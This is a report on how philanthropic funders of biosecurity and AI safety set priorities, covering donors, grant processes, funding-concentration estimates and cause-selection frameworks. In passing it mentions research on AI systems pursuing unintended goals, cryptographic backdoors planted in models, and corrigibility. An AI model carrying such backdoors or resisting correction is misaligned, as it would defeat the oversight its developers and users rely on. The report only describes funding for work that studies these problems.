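# Philanthropic Funding of Biosecurity and AI Safety: How Funders and Program Officers Set Priorities

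## The two fields, their donors and the path of a grant

Biosecurity and AI safety are fields of research and policy that aim to prevent very large disasters. People in biosecurity try to prevent dangerous disease outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, and to limit the harm of those that occur. People in AI safety try to keep increasingly capable AI systems from doing serious damage, either through misuse or by pursuing goals that nobody gave them. Governments and AI companies do some of this work. Universities and nonprofits do much of the rest, and a small number of very rich donors pay for a large part of what they do. These donors and their advisers therefore have unusual influence over which questions researchers can afford to study.

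Many of these donors care most about what specialists call global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR), the risk of a biological event that overwhelms governments and does lasting damage worldwide. Some of the work is engineering. The *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, describes grantees who develop affordable respirators for healthcare staff and other essential workers in a pandemic. Other work involves advising governments. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a university center that briefs senior officials on pandemics, received $1,076,000 from a donor advised by the fund Sentinel Bio, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*. The money was general support, which the center may spend on anything within its mission.

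AI safety also has a technical side and a policy side. On the technical side, Pascal Poupart of the University of Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi of Carleton University have a two-year, $412,500 grant from Coefficient Giving to improve the safety of "multi-agent orchestrators," which are programs that direct several AI agents at once. The team will collect demonstrations of safe and unsafe behavior and train systems to infer the rules that separate them, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a far more abstract paper also funded by Coefficient, describes how to construct goals for an AI system so that it accepts later changes to them.

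Coefficient Giving (2025) argues that both fields need donors because a company at the frontier of AI or biotechnology quickly collects the rewards of a new capability for itself, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall mostly on other people. Governments have a milder form of the same problem, since even a large country captures only a small share of the worldwide benefit from research it pays for. Coefficient Giving depends on finding gaps for donors to fill, so it has an obvious interest in this argument, but the argument is ordinary public-goods economics and fits the examples fairly well. Nobody can charge for preventing a pandemic, and a proof about corrigible goals has no obvious buyer. The argument fits the Waterloo project less well, because an insurer that wants AI agents to handle claims would presumably pay for agents that don't leak private data.

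Governments and companies also fund this work. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest from the online funding platform Manifund, lists a pooled fund of more than £27 million at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the fund's backers. The bulletin also lists a joint program of two US agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, that offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work. In biosecurity, *Map of the biosecurity landscape* includes a collaboration of German universities that the federal research ministry funds.

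A single laboratory often combines several sources of funding. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), a paper from the University of Texas at Austin, lists the National Science Foundation, the research offices of the US Navy and Army, a company, the university itself and Open Philanthropy among one lab's funders. Such a lab can lose one funder and continue its work. Funding concentration is the degree to which a few parties supply or allocate a field's money, while single-funder dependence is one organization's reliance on one donor for most of its budget. A field's funding can be highly concentrated even if some of its laboratories, like this one, have many funders.

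### Who does what

An ordinary grant involves a donor, a foundation or adviser, a program officer and a grantee. Outsiders tend to call the first three "the funder", which hides who makes the decisions.

The most important donors in both fields are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Their foundation, Good Ventures, holds much of their charitable money. It has described itself as having no full-time staff and relying on outside recommendations. Most of those recommendations come from Coefficient Giving, which describes its role for the foundation as "outsourced foundation staff" in *Who We Are*.

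At Coefficient, a program officer finds, investigates and recommends grants in one subject. Other funders call this role a grantmaker or program director. The inquiry before a recommendation is called the grant investigation. The grantee may be a university, a nonprofit, a company or a single researcher.

Coefficient is formally separate from the donors it advises, but Tuna and Moskovitz also help govern it. Tuna chairs the board that governs its grant staff, and Moskovitz sits on that board, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*.

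Funders sometimes regrant, which means they give money to other people or organizations who then choose the final recipients. According to Manifund, Coefficient did this in September 2026, when it transferred its career-transition grant program, along with a grant to support it, to BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organization.

### One grant, and four points where someone sets a priority

In 2025 the University of Texas at Austin received a grant of $1,650,000 over three years for research led by Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist. Good Ventures describes the research as being at the intersection of AI safety and computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a problem inherently requires. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin* dates the grant to May. It is a good grant to trace because it is unremarkable.

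**Choice of cause.** Long before anyone considered Aaronson, Tuna and Moskovitz had decided to fund work on reducing risks from AI, among other problems. Forbes India reports that Tuna spent about a year interviewing hundreds of experts on how to give, and ignored the advice of many to fund what she felt passionate about. She and her advisers settled on three tests: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much further money could achieve). By 2015 they had concluded that AI safety met all three.

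The effect of this choice is visible in Aaronson's own career. He had a private funder for one of his subjects but was still looking for money for the other, quantum computing. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, the post that announced the grant, he wrote that he had applied for several grants to continue his quantum computing work, but that his chances depended partly on whether the National Science Foundation survived as more than a shadow of itself.

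**Strategy within the cause.** "AI safety" covers far more work than any donor can pay for, so the staff must decide which lines of research to favor. One way they do this is through a request for proposals, a public call for applications on listed topics. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, which closed to ordinary applications in April 2025, listed 21 research areas. The staff put a star beside their favorites and a dagger beside topics where they would set a high bar. They said the list leaned toward areas their own evaluators knew and was not a ranking of the most important research.

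Several of Aaronson's topics resemble ones on that list. He planned to work on interpretability (what goes on inside a neural network), cryptographic backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) and how models behave on data unlike their training data. Neither he nor Good Ventures says whether he applied through the call. He had already thought about these topics while working at OpenAI, so the overlap is weak evidence that the funder's list shaped his agenda, and may just have made him easy to fund.

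**Choice of grantee.** Program officers become involved at this stage. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual sequence, which begins with a conversation and a short write-up for senior colleagues. If they agree, the program officer spends one to three months investigating and asks for around 20 hours of the applicant's time. The program officer then sends a fuller write-up to a manager and the senior leadership, who decide whether to approve the grant. In effect, they judge whether it clears the funding bar, the expected value per dollar below which a funder declines, though for catastrophic risks the staff often have to do this without a formal calculation.

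The recommendation then goes to the body that will pay, such as Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund (a charitable account from which a donor can recommend gifts). That body makes its own legal checks and has the formal power to refuse, but more than 99.5 percent of conditionally approved grants have gone on to receive money, and in most of the exceptions the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. In practice, the adviser chooses the grantee some weeks before the foundation that pays formally decides.

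The last set of priorities concerns a grant's size, length, purpose and reporting requirements. Aaronson's grant names a leader and a broad area, so it is narrower than general support but still gives him a great deal of freedom. He said that he would use it to build a group of students and postdocs, and that he hoped the group would also act as a kind of "consulting shop" for anyone in the field with a theoretical problem. Coefficient Giving requires no formal written reports by default, but an investigator commonly checks in about every six months, and a renewal requires a new investigation.

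A funder that requires little reporting can still influence its grantees. A three-year grant that pays salaries gives its recipient freedom at first, but by the third year, when those salaries will soon need new funding, the recipient has a strong reason to consider the funder's views. How far researchers bend to that pressure is an empirical question that can't be answered from the grant terms alone.

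### The main funders

Coefficient Giving grew out of two other organizations. GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded in 2007, searched for the most cost-effective charities, and Tuna and Moskovitz created Good Ventures in May 2011, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Good Ventures*. The two organizations began working together that year as GiveWell Labs, which became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 (EA Forum). The project became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). When it changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it also turned its program areas into funds that other donors can join, though Moskovitz and Tuna's money still dominates.

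Much of this history is tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and effort do the most good. Its followers have tended to favor cheap, well-tested help for very poor people, such as malaria prevention, and work to reduce risks that could kill enormous numbers of people in the future. The movement's best-known donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud, and Tuna told Forbes India that she prefers to stress the ideas over the label. Many funders in both fields share the movement's habits of thought, particularly comparing causes before choosing one, though Wellcome and Schmidt Sciences have different origins.

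Wellcome is a London foundation established in 1936, when the pharmaceutical manufacturer Henry Wellcome left his company to trustees who were to spend the proceeds on medical research. It funds its work from its own investments and employs its own staff, so no living donor directs its decisions. Its biosecurity work is much smaller than its related work on infectious disease.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy created Schmidt Sciences in 2024 to bring most of their science giving into one organization, according to the Observer. It mainly funds academic research, and AI safety is one modest program in a portfolio that also includes work to make AI more capable.

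The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It uses part-time evaluators rather than a conventional team of program officers. The evaluators state how much they value each applicant, and a procedure called the S-process combines their answers into one allocation. Moskovitz, the largest donor in AI safety, joined Tallinn as a second funder in 2026, so he now also gives through a fund that Coefficient does not run.

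Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018 by the barrister Natalie Cargill, mainly advises wealthy donors. Its staff design giving strategies and recommend grants, and it also runs pooled funds, including one for frontier AI. A grantee may therefore receive money from a donor whose only connection to the field is through Longview.

Sentinel Bio is a philanthropic fund for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Its chief executive and co-founder, Claire Qureshi, came from the vaccine maker Novavax, where she helped lead global partnerships for the company's COVID-19 vaccine, according to the Hertz Foundation profile *Claire Qureshi*. For now, Sentinel emphasizes risks where new technology meets biology, so its interests are closer to Coefficient's than to Wellcome's.

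The OpenAI Foundation is the newest of the large funders. This nonprofit is unusual because it owns a large stake in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so its wealth rises with the value of a company whose products AI safety researchers study. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's "AI resilience" team, which covers defenses against biological threats as well as the safety of AI models. In June 2026 the foundation said that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for this work, but Manifund found that it had still not published a list of them by November 1.

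## How much money there is and how concentrated it is

On November 1, 2026, Manifund listed thirteen funders of AI safety whose expected giving for the year totals about $1.85 billion, compared with about $566 million in 2025. Nobody seems to keep a similar running list for biosecurity. A 2024 estimate put philanthropic spending on biosecurity at about $1 billion a year, but most of that money paid for vaccines, disease surveillance and basic research on infection, and only a small fraction went to work aimed specifically at global catastrophes.

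Whether either field counts as concentrated depends on whether one counts donors, the people who choose recipients, or the outlooks those people hold. The money may come from few donors, which matters most when one of them leaves. Few people may choose the recipients, regardless of whose money it is, and then one person's misjudgment can close off a line of work. Or many people may choose but share assumptions about which problems are important and what would help, so an applicant rejected by one will probably be rejected by the rest.

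Control over grant decisions can be much more or less concentrated than the money itself. In 2025, twelve evaluators recommended grants on behalf of a single donor, Jaan Tallinn, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). By contrast, at least sixteen public bodies, companies and foundations support The Alignment Project, the British government's pooled research fund, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, but the institute runs the selection.

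### The index for AI safety

The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure concentration in markets, works for funders too. One takes each funder's share of the total, squares it, and adds up the squares:

$$H = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

H is 1 with a single funder and 0.1 with ten equal funders. It is also the probability that two dollars picked at random from the pool came from the same funder, and 1/H is the number of equal funders that would give the same H.

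Four of the larger funders on Manifund's list have not yet come up in this report. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit interested in AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and concentrates on Europe and Asia. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, runs grant rounds modeled on the S-process. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which makes fast grants to fill urgent gaps.

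| Funder | 2025, $m | Share | Expected 2026, $m | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
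| AISTOF | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
| Five smaller funders | 17.2 | 3.0% | 53 | 2.9% |
| **Total** | **566.2** | | **1,852** | |
| **Herfindahl index** | **0.54** | | **0.33** | |

Coefficient's squared share accounts for 0.52 of the concentration index's 0.54 in 2025 and 0.29 of its 0.33 in 2026, so the index mostly measures Coefficient's size relative to all other funders. AI safety funding was as concentrated as if it came from about 1.8 equal-sized funders in 2025 and about 3 in 2026.

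Coefficient more than doubled its giving over the same period. Its share fell only because the other funders' giving grew faster, from $157 million to $852 million. Most of that new money is hard for outsiders to apply for. By Manifund's count, only six of the thirteen funders take general applications, and those six expect to give about $142 million, or 8 percent of the total. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work, Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals, and Astralis takes no unsolicited requests. A researcher whom Coefficient turns down therefore has far fewer alternatives than an index of 0.33 would suggest, unless one of these funders approaches them first.

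### How far to trust the figures

Manifund describes many of its entries as best guesses, and some of the faults are large enough to move the result.

The 2025 figure for Coefficient adds $324.3 million from its AI fund to $85.0 million from a second fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Both numbers come from Coefficient's public database, which omits some grants. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 (up from $168 million in 2024), more than the database shows for the whole AI fund. If $351 million is used as the 2025 figure, Coefficient's share is 69 percent and the index is 0.50, and adding the second fund raises them to 74 percent and 0.56.

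Astralis has no 2025 figure, although it had deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If $30 million of that fell in 2025, the index would be 0.49. The 2025 index is therefore probably between 0.49 and 0.56, and Coefficient stays at around 70 percent under all of these corrections.

Double counting matters very little. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants itself, so some dollars may appear in both rows. AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund, so those may also appear twice. These sums are small for the field, and removing BlueDot from the 2026 column would raise Coefficient's share by about a third of a percentage point.

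Several totals also include money for other causes. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its interests, which include animal welfare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations included roughly $2.5 million for biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's entry, however, may be too low. Manifund took the $1 billion figure from a statement about catastrophic risks as a whole, but Coefficient says it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, plus additional money for biosecurity.

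Money committed in one year may also be spent over several. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI work in August 2026 alone, and some of its biggest grants last for years. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, will receive $68 million over three. Grantees will therefore spend well under $1.85 billion in 2026, and some of the money behind the apparent boom will pay salaries in 2028.

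The most serious weakness is that the 2026 column consists largely of forecasts. In a summer 2026 edition, Manifund expected $350 million from Longview and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By November those figures were $200 million and $64 million. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down, and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess based on grants it has yet to publish.

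If the OpenAI Foundation made no grants this year and Longview again directed $75 million, its 2025 total for all causes, Coefficient's share would be 68 percent and the index 0.47, barely below the lowest reasonable figure for 2025. This scenario is too pessimistic, because Longview says it expects a substantially bigger year. Still, most of the apparent fall in concentration depends on these two organizations roughly carrying out their stated plans.

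Other estimates show how uncertain these totals are. In autumn 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Western philanthropists give AI safety between $250 million and $600 million a year, and predicted well over $1 billion by the next year. The current estimate matches Manifund's total for 2025 but is far below its total for 2026, probably because the newsletter relied on older grants.

Manifund also runs Trace, a database of grants. *Announcing Trace* (2026) reports that it held $2.8 billion of grants from more than 700 funders when it launched in August. By November it held $3.5 billion from more than 800. The list of thirteen therefore omits hundreds of funders, though most of them must be tiny or long inactive, since Trace goes back two decades. Trace would be a poor basis for an index. Manifund (2026) warns that AI software assigned most of the cause labels and that some funders'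 totals are guesses. The database also includes animal welfare grants that came with Coefficient's records.

### Counting donors, deciders and outlooks

Some funds share donors, so the index so far is not quite right to treat each fund as a separate source. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026 recommended $63.13 million. According to Manifund, Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of that and Dustin Moskovitz is paying $29.03 million, or 46 percent. Both men also fund Lightcone Commons. A tentative list from July had Tallinn giving $10 million and Moskovitz about $5 million to its first round.

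Moskovitz and Tuna supply about 56 percent of the 2026 total if one counts everything Coefficient gives as their money, which exaggerates a little, and adds Moskovitz's part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. Counting the money this way raises the index from 0.33 to 0.35. But Longview and Astralis channel money from many donors, and if each of those donors is small, the index by source drops back to 0.33. The two corrections cancel by luck, but as a result, concentration across the whole field is about the same whether one counts funds or donors.

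A nonprofit with grants from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons appears to have three funders, but most of its budget could come from Moskovitz. Anyone assessing whether an organization depends on a single funder therefore has to trace each grant to its original donor.

AI safety funding looks less concentrated, at least on paper, if you count the people who make the decisions. Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder, reports that it has 43 people on AI-focused grantmaking teams and that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Some smaller funders leave each person responsible for far more money. AISTOF expects to give $40 million with about one full-time staff member. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation's team to give $250 million, and the foundation has publicly named three people on that team.

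Coefficient's 43 grantmakers are only partly independent of one another. They specialize and presumably disagree, but they work for the same leadership, which sets their budgets and hires their colleagues. Counting them as either 43 independent judges or one would therefore be wrong, which leaves no clear unit for a Herfindahl index of decision-making.

It is even harder to measure how much these funders share an outlook, but there are some clues. An applicant to several of them could encounter some of the same people more than once. Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 and for Lightcone Commons in 2026. Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program, and the person who led that program left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026.

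Overlapping staff don't necessarily agree, however, and the donors want different things. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches. Many other funders would consider Macroscopic's interest in the welfare of AI systems premature. If every funder on Manifund's list except the OpenAI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the GTR AI Safety Fund (a new program financed by the German investor Jan Beckers) were counted as one bloc, it would have 85 percent of the expected 2026 money. That is the most any single school of thought could hold, and the true figure must be much lower because these funders differ so much.

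These funders are all based in the West. ChinaTalk reports that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money". Companies supplied 77 percent of Chinese charitable giving in 2023, most of it for established causes such as health and education, and a 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. State-backed laboratories do most of the country's safety work. Even if Western funding were much less concentrated, Chinese safety researchers would still depend mostly on their government.

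### Biosecurity: 4 percent and 80 percent

The biosecurity figures need more caution because the only field-wide estimate dates from 2024 and took a researcher under contract to Open Philanthropy no more than 40 hours. The researcher searched the web for terms such as "bioweapons" or "disease surveillance" combined with words like "foundation" and "grant", noted which foundations came up, and made a low and a high guess of each one's annual spending. The estimate covered more than 100 foundations.

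The guesses added up to between $780 million and $1.6 billion. As a check, the researcher assumed that about 1 percent of worldwide philanthropic spending on public health went to biosecurity, which gave an upper limit of $1.3 billion. The final estimate was about $1 billion a year.

Four funders dominated. Wellcome spent about $370 million, the Gates Foundation about $330 million, CEPI (an international coalition that finances vaccines against epidemic diseases) about $180 million, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation about $110 million. Some of CEPI's money comes from the Gates Foundation, so these figures also include some double counting. Taken at face value, they give a Herfindahl index of about 0.2, equivalent to five funders of equal size.

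Readers also found two errors in the estimate. The researcher had forgotten to divide each foundation's spending among its focus areas, which distorted the breakdown by subject, and had read a five-year US budget request of $88.2 billion as an annual figure. Actual US spending on biosecurity was about $24 billion in 2023. Neither error affected the foundations' totals. But the corrected breakdown is still rough at best, since it puts philanthropic spending on antimicrobial resistance at $114 million a year, about half of what an independent source suggested.

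Effective-altruist funders gave only about 4 percent of the $1 billion. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million, Effective Giving gave $10 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Founders Pledge (a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving) each gave under $2 million. But when a reader asked whether effective altruists might supply more than 80 percent of philanthropic money specifically for global catastrophic biological risks (GCBRs), the researcher said, without much confidence, that this seemed right.

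Both figures can be true because they are shares of different totals. Four percent of $1 billion is $40 million. The researcher thought it very unlikely that work specifically on catastrophic biological risks received more than 5 percent of the $1 billion, or $50 million, and $40 million is 80 percent of $50 million.

This estimate is circular, however. The researcher had no separate count of GCBR spending and filled that category by adding up the biosecurity budgets of effective-altruist funders, so those funders were bound to appear dominant. The better evidence is that the researcher searched for GCBR work outside effective altruism and found little beyond policy groups such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which also took Open Philanthropy's money. I would trust the claim that effective-altruist funders provide most GCBR funding, but I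 would not rely on the 80 percent figure.

How concentrated biosecurity funding looks depends on which work is counted. A fast vaccine platform or a good surveillance network would also help against an engineered pandemic, even if its funder only had influenza in mind. If such work is included, Wellcome and Gates lead the field and the index is about 0.2. Counting only work whose stated purpose is preventing catastrophe raises the index to between 0.40 and 0.55, depending on whether the missing $10 million or so came from other small donors. Under this narrower definition, biosecurity funding was about as concentrated in 2024 as AI safety funding was in 2025.

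The 80 percent figure counts several donors together because they share an outlook. Open Philanthropy alone accounted for $30 million, or about 60 percent, of the same $50 million.

The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has since increased its giving quickly. It reports biosecurity grants of $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by September. There is no newer total for the field, but if all other funders' combined giving had stayed at about $970 million, Coefficient's share of the broad field would have risen from 3 percent to about 13 percent. Its share of the narrow field has probably risen too, unless the other GCBR funders have also grown fivefold. The OpenAI Foundation, which appointed a head of bio-resilience in July 2026, might grow that much.

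### Governments and companies

Governments spend far more on biosecurity than private donors do. The 2024 estimate put government spending worldwide at up to $100 billion a year, possibly half that. US government spending alone was about $24 billion in 2023, many times what all foundations spent together. Much of this money goes to ordinary public health and defense, so the totals are of little use in working out who funds the narrower work on global catastrophic biological risks.

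The newest British government funding is closer to what these donors care about. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that the October 2026 Budget set aside £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, £100 million of it for a new laboratory. The other £65 million will pay for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The total, about $220 million, is more than Coefficient had given to biosecurity in 2026 by September, though the government may spread it over several years.

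In AI safety, by contrast, one private grant roughly matched a national government's headline increase for its main AI safety body. The same Budget gave the AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release, an additional £120 million, or about $161 million by the conversion in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant was $160 million, to a new alignment research organization called Resolution.

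The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is much smaller, but it is the clearest case of governments, companies and philanthropists pooling their money. It funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million and reached £27 million in February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty won grants of between £50,000 and £1 million.

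The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could govern AI systems, and Stanford researchers who want to make the outcome of training more predictable. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. According to Business Today, the company said its money would not "influence the existing process" of selection. This is fairly believable because OpenAI joined an existing program with many other backers, although a donor's statement is weak evidence about its own influence.

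The program had many donors, but researchers who had planned around a second round depended on the institute's decision alone. In February the institute said that applications would open again in the summer. By August it had closed the program to applications and said that it was unlikely to run a similar one in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Companies' other contributions are mostly in kind. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to Manifund. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for their models to the UK biosecurity initiative, more than the government is contributing. Both figures are based on the companies' own prices, and their actual costs are presumably lower. Cash contributions are much smaller.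 Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, has committed $5 million to safety research. The Frontier Model Forum set up an industry fund in 2023 with a little over $10 million, but it appears to be winding down.

These totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which could be larger than any outside grant program. Those teams can study unreleased models, but they answer to the company. For independent researchers who need funding, the philanthropic totals still matter most. Those totals may soon change again if Anthropic's founders honor their pledge to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

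## How Coefficient Giving, Wellcome and Schmidt Sciences choose what to fund

Coefficient Giving expects to give more to AI safety this year than all the other funders on Manifund's list combined, so its way of comparing causes matters more than any other funder's. Its *Strategic Cause Selection*, published in November 2025, argues that choosing a cause is a philanthropist's most important decision, and that most philanthropists choose because of an inspiring teacher, a relative's illness or a story that moved them. Wellcome and Schmidt Sciences compare a narrower range of causes, because Wellcome has to spend its money on health and Schmidt Sciences mostly funds academic science.

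### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Nobody can measure the cost-effectiveness of a whole cause directly, so Coefficient's staff use importance, neglectedness and tractability as stand-ins for it. EA Concepts, an online glossary of effective altruism, describes the framework as informal, and Coefficient mostly treats it as a checklist. Effective altruists have also given the factors units, so that they multiply to the good done by one more dollar:

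$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

From left to right, the fractions after the equals sign are importance, tractability and neglectedness. The units in the middle cancel, which leaves good done per dollar. Here is an example with two diseases, in which all the numbers are invented.

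| Invented figures | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years gained by solving 1% of the problem | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of the problem solved by 1% more resources | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Current annual spending | $100 million | $5 million |
| Increase in resources from one extra dollar | 0.000001% | 0.00002% |
| Healthy years gained per extra dollar | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Cost of one healthy year | $500 | $125 |

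Disease B does a fifth of the harm but receives a twentieth of the money, so an extra dollar spent on it does four times as much good.

This result holds only for small additions. If tractability stays at 0.2, each doubling of the budget solves about another 14 percent of the problem and costs twice as much as the one before. Once spending on disease B reaches $20 million, the next dollar does no more good there than it would against disease A. A donor who raised B's budget from $5 million to $50 million would pay an average of about $490 per healthy year, nearly four times the figure in the table. This limit matters for Coefficient because its grants can be large enough to change how neglected a field is.

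Coefficient Giving's 2018 article *Cause Selection* listed the three tests without ranking them. Coefficient now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago, and somewhat less on tractability.

Weighting the factors differently is reasonable if some of the estimates are much worse than others. Taken literally, though, weights make no sense in a multiplication, since doubling any factor doubles the answer. A program officer who could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about tractability should treat most causes as fairly close to average on tractability and choose between them using the better-measured factors. Coefficient gives a similar explanation. It has found tractability hard to judge over the medium term, and cites its early support for the campaign to build more housing in American cities, which looked hopeless for years and then won major changes in the law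 in New York and California. But this is one success picked out afterwards, and it would be more useful to know how many of the causes that looked hopeless at the start still look hopeless.

### Whether neglect is a sign of opportunity

Neglectedness is the easiest factor to misuse. A problem can attract little money because the people it harms are poor or because no company can profit from solving it, and in those cases a donor may well find cheap opportunities. But it can also be neglected because competent people tried to solve it and gave up, or because it needs a scientific idea that money can't readily buy.

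The formula accounts for this only if someone estimates tractability separately and honestly. Suppose disease B has a small budget because every promising treatment failed. Its tractability might then be 0.02 instead of 0.2, and a healthy year would cost $1,250, making B less cost-effective than A. B loses its advantage once its tractability falls below 0.05, a quarter of the figure in the table, and errors of that size must be common.

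Coefficient Giving points out that cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year compared with $800 million for tuberculosis. A donor can't tell from these figures what another dollar of tuberculosis research would achieve. Doctors can already cure most tuberculosis with antibiotics, so part of the remaining problem is getting diagnosis and drugs to patients.

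Lead poisoning is a better example. It causes more than 1.5 million deaths a year, but it attracted only $10 million to $15 million in annual philanthropy before Coefficient launched a fund for it in 2024. There was also evidence that lead exposure could be reduced. After researchers found lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the authorities acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30 percent. That result is a large part of the case for the fund, along with neglect. The fund deployed $42 million in its first year.

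A field can also be so small that a little money doesn't help. A stockpile that covers 2 percent of a country's essential workers won't keep its power stations running, and a half-built laboratory produces no results. In such cases early dollars do less good than later ones, the reverse of what the formula assumes. Coefficient says in its experience the first dollars into a neglected field can be especially effective. It may be right on average, but the people making that judgment also chose the fields.

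AI safety is now hard to judge for funders who favor neglected fields, because giving to it is on course to more than triple in 2026. If nothing else had changed, an extra dollar this year would do less than a third as much good as an extra dollar last year. More money will probably follow. According to The Next Web, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away a tenth of that each year and only 2 percent of the gifts went to AI safety, the field would gain another $740 million a year.

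Coefficient is nevertheless expanding. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking has come to expect AI to transform society sooner, citing the progress of AI coding agents and the revenue of AI companies, among other evidence. Coefficient also argues that organizations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in two years, and that a bigger field would make better use of the new donors' money when it comes. These arguments about importance and timing may well be right, but someone who doubts that powerful AI is close has much less reason to accept them, and the old argument that hardly anyone funds this work no longer holds.

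Coefficient Giving says a cause doesn't have to be neglected, because a donor with expertise can find good opportunities in a crowded field. That is sensible, but it makes the method harder for outsiders to check, because neglectedness rules out few causes if expertise can justify funding a crowded one.

### Hits, worldviews and the funding bar

In his 2016 post "Hits-based Giving", Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few investments earn most of the returns and pay for many failures. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill. If philanthropy works like this, a funder should sometimes back a project that will probably fail, and shouldn't wait for experts to agree.

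Suppose a safe $1 million grant reliably produces 2 units of good, while a risky one has a 10 percent chance of producing 50 units. The risky grant is worth 5 units on average, so a funder who can make many such grants should prefer it. If the funder makes ten, there is about a 35 percent chance that all ten will fail.

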